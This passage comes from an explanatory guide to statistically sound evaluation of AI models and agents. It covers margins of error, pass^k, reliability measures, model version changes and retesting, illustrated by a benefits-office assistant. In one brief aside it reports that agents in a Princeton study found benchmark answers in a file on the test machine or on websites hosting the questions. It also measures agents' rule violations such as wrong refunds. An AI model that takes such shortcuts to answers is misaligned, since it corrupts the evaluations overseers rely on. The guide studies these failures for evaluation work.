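Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few sources, because they use only the sources in the test to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu tried a related method that repeatedly resamples whole projects from the results. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

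Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary margin by the square root of the design effect. On SWE-bench, using ρ from ten earlier systems brought the intervals' coverage back to about 94% or 95%, and using ρ from three systems worked nearly as well. The benefits office could likewise estimate ρ from last year's test. It would be better still to avoid the problem by drawing the 400 applications from as many employers as possible, with no more than one from each household.

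### The mixed models in AI 800-3

So far, every estimate has been an average of scores. Keller and colleagues also propose generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple model of this kind, each system has an ability, each case has a difficulty, and the two determine the chance of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the case

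The left side, called the log odds, is 0 when p is 50% and rises without limit as p approaches 100%. An assistant with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance of sorting an application of difficulty 0 correctly, a 95% chance at difficulty −1 and a 50% chance at difficulty 2. The model treats the difficulties in the test as random draws from a wider population, usually one that follows a bell curve. Evaluators can therefore use it to calculate the generalized accuracy, which is the expected accuracy over the whole population.

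Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. All the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The margins of error were widest for a simple average, narrower when evaluators used repeated trials, and narrowest for the mixed model. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

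For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's margins were much too wide because they included random variation from drawing the questions, even though the questions were fixed. In the benefits office, this would be like reporting a margin of 2.4 points after five trials instead of the correct 1.1. With a margin that wide, an evaluator might miss a real decline in a regression test.

Mixed models also estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People and models may struggle with different things, or the labels may be wrong. In the benefits office, an application that was unexpectedly hard for every assistant would be worth checking for a wrong label.

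The statistical models can also separate variation between questions from variation in results on the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Those averages don't show that results were more consistent on a single table question than on a single logic question, but that accuracy varied more across the table questions.

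The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, that log odds are the right scale, and that a case that is hard for one system is equally hard for the others. The worked example doesn't fit the bell curve, because the assistant has no chance of failing on 300 applications, a 50% chance on another 100, and none in between. If assumptions like these are wrong, the narrower margin may be misleading. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check them, and the checks can also reveal faults in the test itself.

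The office has good reason to use the simpler method. NIST accepts that the simple average gives valid margins for generalized accuracy, and an auditor can check it with a spreadsheet. A mixed model is appealing partly because it combines information about each question from many systems, but the office has only one or two. Arawjo adds that these models are hard to fit to small samples, and that Keller and colleagues limited their analysis to pass/fail results.

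The strongest reason to use a more elaborate statistical model is to estimate accuracy for small groups. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) explain that an average over a few questions on one topic is imprecise, while a prediction based on the system's accuracy on other topics may be biased. They propose an estimate that balances the two. With only 20 self-employed applicants, however, relying partly on the results for employees would be risky, because the assistant may handle irregular income badly. The stratified sample avoids this problem by including 100 self-employed applicants.

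### How often researchers report a margin

Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers date from 2018 to 2024, so nearly all appeared before Miller's advice could have had any effect. A more recent audit, *Typed Decision Models* (2026), found better reporting in a much narrower field, early research on one class of models. Even so, 12 of the 27 papers it covered gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

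A published margin can also understate the uncertainty that matters to readers. Wang criticizes the creators of Terminal-Bench for margins that cover only the variation between runs, although most readers want to know how well an agent does such tasks in general. Miller argues that the margins for reading tests in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report were probably too narrow, because Meta ignored the clustering of questions by passage.

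Users of testing software often have to calculate uncertainty themselves. Arawjo reported in September 2026 that Promptfoo, the tool OpenAI recommends as a replacement for its own platform, did not calculate it. If the benefits office moves its tests to Promptfoo, it will have to export the result of every trial and work out the margin of error itself. It should then publish the score with the number of applications, the number of trials and the kind of accuracy. For the assistant in the worked example, it would report a generalized accuracy of 87.5%, plus or minus 2.4 points, from 400 unrelated applications with five trials each.

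## Average accuracy and consistency are different properties

An average accuracy of 87.5% doesn't show how an assistant's errors are distributed across applications. The assistant might fail repeatedly on the same few, or occasionally on any of them. To find out, the benefits office has to run each application several times and look at the results case by case.

### pass@k and pass^k

**pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k trials of a test case succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed. Testers average both over all the cases. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial. Over three trials, the agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time.

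pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a success. If a programmer asks for ten versions of a function and runs automatic checks on each, one correct version is enough. pass^k is useful when every attempt takes effect, as in customer service. The benefits office should use pass^k, because if the assistant gave a live application five different answers, nobody would know which was right.

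Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. To estimate the two measures for a case with n trials and c successes, they used:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

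Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the assistant labels an application correctly in four trials out of five. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five trials, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k consistently gives estimates that are too low.

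### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose Assistant A always succeeds on 300 of the 400 applications and succeeds half the time on the other 100, like the assistant in the earlier calculations. Assistant B has an 87.5% chance of success on every application. For five trials:

pass^5 of A = (300 + 100 × 0.5⁵) / 400 = 76%

pass^5 of B = 0.875⁵ = 51%

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
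| Average accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| pass^5 | 76% | 51% |
| pass^10 | 75% | 26% |
| pass@5 | 99.2% | 99.997% |

In daily use each application gets one trial, so both assistants would mislabel about one in eight. But A's errors are easier to prevent by sending applications to caseworkers. If A's 100 difficult applications share a feature that staff can see in advance, such as self-employment, the office can send all of them to caseworkers, and A will make no mistakes on the rest. B has no difficult group, so it will mislabel about 38 of the other 300 whichever 100 the office sends to caseworkers.

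If the difficult applications have nothing visible in common, the office could run every application five times and send it to a caseworker when the labels disagree. Assuming the assistant only ever chooses one wrong label for a given application, caseworkers would receive about 94 of A's applications and 195 of B's. This check would miss about three of A's errors and almost none of B's.

Repetition can also help B. If the office took the most common of the five labels, B's accuracy would rise to 98%, while A's would stay at 87.5%. This gain depends on B's errors being independent across trials. Real systems seem to be more like A, with the variation concentrated in some of the cases. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 every time, another 12 only sometimes, and 63 never. Its score on the median task barely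 changed between attempts.

The choice of measure can change which of two models looks better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, running each model five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while a team that wants to leave the agent unattended might prefer Astra.

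### Systems that are consistently wrong

An assistant would be perfectly consistent if it labelled every applicant "not eligible" or always applied last year's income limit. Running each application five times would not reveal either fault, because all five labels would be the same.

Real models can have low accuracy but fairly consistent results. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results for an older Anthropic model, reports an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench's airline tasks, but scores of 0.76 out of 1 for consistent outcomes and 0.98 for robustness to changed conditions. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work, found one type of task on which 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and failures recurred when the agents tried again.

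pass^k is a safer headline number than a measure of agreement because a system can't raise it by failing consistently. It also mixes accuracy with consistency, however. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average accuracy, which shows how well successes repeat. With five trials, this gives 0.87 for Assistant A and 0.59 for Assistant B.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that consistency is one of four properties that average accuracy hides. They took the four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long assessed how a system fails as well as how often:

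- **Consistency:** does the system behave the same way when someone repeats a task?
- **Robustness:** does it still work when conditions change slightly?
- **Predictability:** does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- **Safety:** how often does it break the rules, and how bad are the results?

They divide these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The table follows the paper and Princeton University's *Methodology*, but uses a later correction to the formula for outcomes.

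| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average over cases of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a case's trials that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the action frequencies of two successful trials |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − (edits needed to turn one successful trial's sequence into another's / length of the longer one), averaged over pairs |
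| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation / mean), for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, changed formats and rephrasing (three measures) | Accuracy under the changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, across ten bands of confidence weighted by size |
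| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − result)², where a success is 1 and a failure is 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − the average weight of the worst violation in each task that has one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

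Assistant A's true outcome consistency is 0.75, because 300 applications score 1 and the other 100 score 0. Assistant B's is 0.75², or 0.56. Estimates from five trials tend to be higher. Five attempts at a case with a 50% chance of success can't split evenly between success and failure, so the case scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The two measures of actions can give very different results. Suppose the assistant opens the payslip, then the rules, and then enters a label. In the next trial, it opens the rules before the payslip. Both trials contain the same mix of actions, so that score is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 0.33. The order may matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct decisions, but it won't matter to most applicants.

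Calibration and discrimination also measure different things. Suppose Assistant A states 87.5% confidence on every application. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 87.5% of the time. But its discrimination is 0.5, no better than guessing, so a caseworker could not use its confidence to decide which applications to check.

The safety score combines how often violations happen with how severe they are. If the assistant breaks a rule on 20 of 400 applications, 16 times with low severity and four times with high severity, the average severity weight is 0.4. The safety score is then 1 − (0.05 × 0.4), or 0.98, even though four people may have suffered serious harm. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and average only the other three dimensions, using the Brier score alone for predictability.

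### How the Princeton study tested agents

The preprint, released in February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test that calls for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Across more than 500 runs, they did the following:

- They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.
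- GPT-4o wrote five rephrasings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary users.
- The test software triggered simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls.
- It also changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.
- After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the transcripts for rule violations and rated their severity.

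Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had previously solved. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

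Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' discrimination was no better than chance. Rule violations became less frequent, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds.

Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but rephrasing caused large drops in accuracy for some models on GAIA. The result for faults may be less impressive than it sounds because, in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would end in a lasting failure.

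One difficulty with rephrasing is that the new wording has to keep the meaning. One of the study's published examples changes a traveller's three checked bags into "a few bags with me", which omits that the bags are to be checked. An agent that read this and failed to book checked luggage would not have misunderstood the request. The example comes from a more aggressive style of rephrasing than the one used for the main results, but the benefits office should still have a caseworker confirm that each rewritten application deserves the same label as the original.

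### How a faulty answer key distorts the measures

The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy was much higher, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Errors in the answer key affect measured calibration most because they make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose the assistant correctly labels an application "eligible" with 95% confidence, but the office's records wrongly list it as "not eligible". The grader records a confident mistake. If the assistant gives the same answer five times, the grader marks it wrong five times, so its outcome consistency is still perfect. An office that sees high consistency and terrible calibration should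 therefore check its labels before blaming the assistant.

### Results on newer models

The final version of the study covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, reports that these four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability had not improved at nearly the same rate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark.

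The dashboard also corrects two problems in the preprint. The original formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to any case whose trials did not all agree, so the preprint's scores, which ranged from 30% to 75%, made agents look less consistent than they were. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a case with four successes in five trials. Agents had also been able to find some of GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host the questions, and the researchers blocked those routes.

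Other groups have since found large gaps between occasional and repeated success:

- Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 trials each. Claude Opus 5 led with an average of 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks, but on only 10.93% every time.
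- In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, scores fell by about 31 points when the requirement rose from one success in five trials to five.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton measures to five agents built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents passed 93% of their trials at reproducing published research, but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. In the Princeton study, agents on τ-bench were badly overconfident. A benefits office that used stated confidence to decide which applications caseworkers should review could therefore send them too few with an overconfident assistant and nearly all with an underconfident one.

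### What Princeton proposed to NIST

In March 2026 the researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard aim of evaluation in AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark tests. Princeton University proposed that:

- evaluators should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and also vary the wording, data formats and infrastructure;
- they should ask systems for their confidence and compare it with the results;
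- reports should show how results varied on each task, and give the worst outcomes as well as the average;
- developers should release transcripts, because a final score can't show whether an agent broke a rule along the way;
- nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance.

The comment also asks evaluators to state whether a person will review the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be suitable for drafting labels that a caseworker checks, but not for deciding claims on its own.

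### Objections to the measures

NIST's draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton replies that a single trial per task can't measure consistency, however many tasks there are. For the benefits office, five ordinary runs, five with rephrased applications, one with faults and one with changed formats make 4,800 trials, which cost a modest $1,440 at 30 cents each. Longer agent tasks can cost far more. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests adding runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious, which is a sensible way to limit the cost.

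Two tests, one of them with 26 tasks, are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. Neither covers fields such as healthcare or law, a limitation raised in a public review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and add that they used only one scaffold for each test. Later studies suggest that the gap between one success and repeated success is general, but they provide much less support for the claim that reliability has improved slowly over time, because most of them compare models at a single point in time.

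The researchers argue that developers need to do more than raise accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, that unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

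Their own data partly support the objection. The six most reliable agents on the dashboard are also the six most accurate. Part of that link comes from the reliability formula, because greater accuracy can raise an agent's overall reliability without any change in how it judges its own work. For example, an agent that always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.59 if it is right half the time. In *OpenGameEval*, the rankings by average accuracy and by five successes out of five had a correlation of 0.90.

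Accuracy is therefore a good guide to consistency when systems differ widely in accuracy. It is less useful for choosing between close competitors, such as Opus 5.5 and Astra, which is often the choice a buyer faces.

Weighting all the measures equally does not suit every use. A benefits office should care much more about wrongful refusals than about variation in processing time, and a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use. The PREreview review also questions relying on confidence ratings that can change with the wording of the question, and on a model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues say they chose their measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, and that users should set the weights to suit their own purposes.

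*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a narrower set of measures, all based on success, and calculates their uncertainty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* keeps the wider set but doesn't combine it into one score, and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before any runs. That would suit the benefits office, because an assistant that changed its decision when an applicant worded the same facts differently could then fail despite a good average.

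## Repeating an evaluation when the model changes

A test result describes the assistant on the day of the test. The benefits office may use the assistant for years, and the model behind it will change during that time, sometimes with months of warning and sometimes with none. The office needs to notice when the assistant differs from the one it tested and find out whether the difference matters to applicants.

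### What counts as the same model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and changing them produces a different model. But an assistant can also behave differently when its weights stay the same.

| What changes | Example | Does the model's name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The office moves from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| The model a name points to | "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a new model in January 2026 and again in May | No |
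| A product's instructions or defaults | Claude Code began telling models to keep answers short | No |
| Safeguards | A provider's new safety filter blocks applications that mention domestic violence | No |
| Serving | The provider's servers start rounding numbers differently | No |

A snapshot keeps the weights fixed, so the office should always request the model by a snapshot's name. It can be hard to tell which names refer to snapshots. OpenAI puts a date in the name, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic did the same until its Claude 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a newer name such as "claude-opus-5" has no date but still refers to one fixed snapshot, while the undated "claude-sonnet-4-5" pointed to the latest dated version.

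Short model names are more ambiguous than full ones because the version they refer to can depend on the platform. In Claude Code, Anthropic lists "sonnet" as Sonnet 5.5 on its own interface, Sonnet 4.6 on its AWS platform and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. Two offices that both report testing "Sonnet" may therefore have tested different models.

A deployed system can change even when its model snapshot stays the same. Anthropic warns that the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens can be updated separately from the model. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause.

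### Retirement and notice periods

A snapshot is available only until its provider retires it. The table covers the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, and two Google services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Anthropic's policy comes from its *Model deprecations*, the Gemini API's comes from Google's list of models, and Google Cloud's is given as it stood in May 2026. The recent Gemini cases come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

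| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| Gemini API | At least two weeks for previews; two to four weeks in recent cases for stable models | Go to a newer model in several recent cases |
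| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access in the last month | Usually fail |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and it gave only three months' notice for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic has recently kept close to its minimum notice period. It announced Opus 4.5's retirement on November 23, 2026, and the model will stop working 60 days later, on January 22. That is a short time for a public office to test a replacement, fix any problems and get approval, especially over the holidays. The office would do better to test each likely replacement when it comes out.

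The office should also check retirement dates itself. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through the Claude API, but tells those on cloud platforms not to rely on an email. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own dates. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model information that software can request, so the office's harness could check it daily.

Google's practice of rerouting requests is the most dangerous for anyone relying on an old test result. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was a stable model, and Google says stable models "usually don't change".

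Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar way. On September 18, it told existing users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro on November 2 and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. If the benefits office had tested its assistant on 2.5 Pro and missed the announcement, it would now be sorting claims with a model it had never tested.

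The office would notice a failed request immediately, but it might miss one that was rerouted to another model. To catch rerouting, the harness should record the model name returned with each response, where the provider supplies it, and stop if the name is unexpected.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

A well-known early study also shows how hard it is to interpret changes in a model's behaviour over time. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

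Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost everything prime and the June version almost everything composite, so they concluded that neither could tell primes from composites. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test.

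The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that worked exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version was no worse at programming, but it had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the grader tried to run the marks as part of the program.

The change could still do harm. Any product that passed GPT-4's answers straight to another program would have broken in June, just as a stray full stop could make the case system reject a label. The benefits office should score the label exactly as the case system receives it, and separately score whether the assistant chose the right label, ignoring formatting. The first score shows whether the service works, and the second shows whether developers should fix the format or the judgement.

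### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude got worse in August and September 2025 with no new model. Three faults overlapped:

- From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
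- From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally made very unlikely tokens look likely. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- Also from August 25, a fault in the code that picks tokens sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The fault in picking tokens came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but its software converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to run faster. Different parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A shortcut for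 finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks didn't show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error in one step might not change the final answer. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. But Anthropic considers its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem.

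The benefits office's test would probably have missed the routing error too. At a rate of 0.8%, about three of its 400 applications would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the assistant had got all three wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by less than one point, which is smaller than the ordinary difference between two runs. The error also affected some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

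Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It warned that this could slightly change which tokens the model considers, so a repair is also a reason to retest.

Anthropic's tests missed problems again in spring 2026, when changes to Claude Code made the product worse. LeadDev dates the changes to March 4, March 26 and April 16. Because each change affected different users at different times, the result looked like general inconsistency. Anthropic reports that at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw depended on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

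These two accounts are good evidence that a provider's own tests can miss a real decline, but they can't show how often this happens. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, so smaller faults, at Anthropic or elsewhere, may never become public.

### How to repeat the test

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the assistant's model. The benefits office could test the replacement like this:

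1. Keep the 400 applications, their correct labels and the graders the same.
2. Record the same details as for the original test, plus the version of the provider's interface.
3. Run the old and new versions in the same week, alternating between them, with several trials per application. A slow server or a changed web page is then likely to affect both.
4. Compare the results application by application.
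5. Read every application on which the two versions disagree.
6. Adjust the prompt for the new version if necessary, using other applications, and test again.
7. Add new applications, and run both versions on them.

The office should first change only the model. If it rewrites the prompt at the same time and the score falls, it won't know which change caused the drop. The old prompt may suit the new model poorly, so the office should then adjust it before deciding on the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document each such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

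Some settings can't stay the same. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. If the office tested its old model at temperature 0, it can't test the new one that way. It should also run the old model at the default temperature, through an earlier version of the interface, to see how much of the difference in results comes from the setting.

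The office should include the prompts in its own copies of its test materials. OpenAI let developers store prompts on its servers and call them by name, but scheduled that feature to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the office runs each version once on the 400 applications. The old version gets 360 right and the new one 372.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
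|---|---|---|
| Old version right (360) | 336 | 24 |
| Old version wrong (40) | 36 | 4 |

The new version corrects 36 errors and makes 24 new ones, for a net gain of 12 applications, or 3 points. Only the 60 applications on which the versions disagree provide any information about which is better. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(36 + 24 − (36 − 24)² / 400) / 400 = 3.8 points

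The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 6.8 points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 would occur about 15% of the time.

Readers could not see this from the totals alone. If the new version had corrected 12 errors and made no new ones, the scores would still be 360 and 372, but the margin of error would be only 1.7 points and the improvement would be clear.

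Whether a gain of 3 points with a margin of 3.8 is good enough depends on what the office needs to show. The *Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google's developer forum, advises checking that the new model's output is at least as good as the old one's. No finite test can rule out a tiny loss, so the office should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept. If it had chosen one point, this result would pass, because the largest loss in the range is 0.8 points.

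But 24 applicants now get a wrong label where the old version gave them a right one. The office should compare the kinds of errors the new version corrected with the kinds it introduced. Perhaps the 36 corrected errors had sent applications to a caseworker needlessly, which took up staff time, while the 24 new errors label eligible people "not eligible". The new version would then do more harm despite its higher score.

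Some of the reversals will be random. The assistant in the earlier calculations had a 50% chance of getting each of 100 applications right. If the office ran that assistant twice with nothing changed, the two runs would disagree on about 50 of them, with about 25 going from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. A list of 24 new errors may therefore contain few or no errors caused by the model change.

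The office can find the real regressions by running each of the 24 applications another ten times with both versions. Suppose the results for 16 vary under both versions, while the results for the other eight are always right under the old version and always wrong under the new one. Those eight are regressions, and someone should look for what they have in common. If they are all from self-employed people, the office could send self-employed applicants to caseworkers until the developers fix the fault.

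The office shouldn't include these extra trials in the overall score. It picked the 24 because they had gone wrong once, so on average their results will be better the second time, which would make the new version look better than it is. For a more precise overall comparison, the office should repeat all 400. Running each one five times with each version takes 4,000 trials, which cost $1,200 at 30 cents each.

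### When the old version or the grader is gone

If the old model has been retired, the office can still compare its stored labels with the new version's, application by application. But it can't run the old model on new applications or find out which of its past errors were random. It also can't tell whether changes to the servers, the harness or the government website affected the results, so a gain of 3 points since last year might come entirely from a repaired document reader.

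Anthropic acknowledges that researchers comparing models lose access to the ones it retires. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date. A benefits office can't count on either, so it should run the old version many times while it is still available, using a wider set of applications than it needs that day.

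An outside auditor who has never used the old model may have even less time to test it, because Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement.

A new grader can also distort the comparison. Suppose the old grader passed 89% of the old assistant's explanations. The office then replaces both the assistant and the grader, and the new grader passes 87% of the new assistant's explanations. If the new grader passes only 84% of the old assistant's stored explanations, the new assistant is 3 points better on the same grader, and the 2-point fall from 89% to 87% came from the new grader being stricter.

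A stricter grader may be catching more faults or just rejecting good explanations, so the office should check it against the experts' judgements, as it did with the old one.

Changes in the law can also make parts of the test out of date. If the income limit rises, the correct labels for some applications change, and the office has to update them before it attributes errors to the assistant. It should keep reporting the score on the unaffected applications separately, so that those results stay comparable from year to year.

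### When to test again

Anthropic recommends running a regression test continuously to catch drift. Running all 400 applications every day would be wasteful, so the office can match the size of the test to the event:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new target for an old name | All 400 applications on both versions, with several trials |
| A change to the prompt, tools or filters | The regression test, then all 400 before release |
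| A fault or repair that the provider announces | Applications of the affected kind, such as photographed payslips |
| A new grader | The grading of stored explanations |
| A new rule or income limit | Applications near the limit, with updated labels |
| A sudden change in live results | The regression test, on the same day |
| No known change | A small regression test every week, and all 400 every few months |

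The weekly test is meant to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the office picks 100 applications that the assistant gets right 99.5% of the time, and investigates whenever it gets three or more wrong. If nothing has changed, the office will still investigate about one week in 70. If accuracy on these applications falls to 95%, the office has an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. If it falls only to 98%, the chance is about 32% a week, so noticing would typically take two or three weeks. Each test costs $30.

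It still wouldn't catch a fault as rare as Anthropic's routing error in early August, or one that affects only unusual applications. The 100 easy cases are, by design, the ones a slightly worse assistant is most likely to still get right.

The harness should record more than whether each answer is right. Anthropic suggests tracking response time, cost, errors and token use on the same fixed tasks. These can change before the score does. According to Releasebot's copy of Google's notes, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will move to Gemini 4 Carbon on December 15, and the new model may use more tokens on complex tasks, which can make it slower and more expensive. If the assistant's average response doubled in length, the office would have good reason to ask what had changed, even if every label was still correct.

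### Watching live applications

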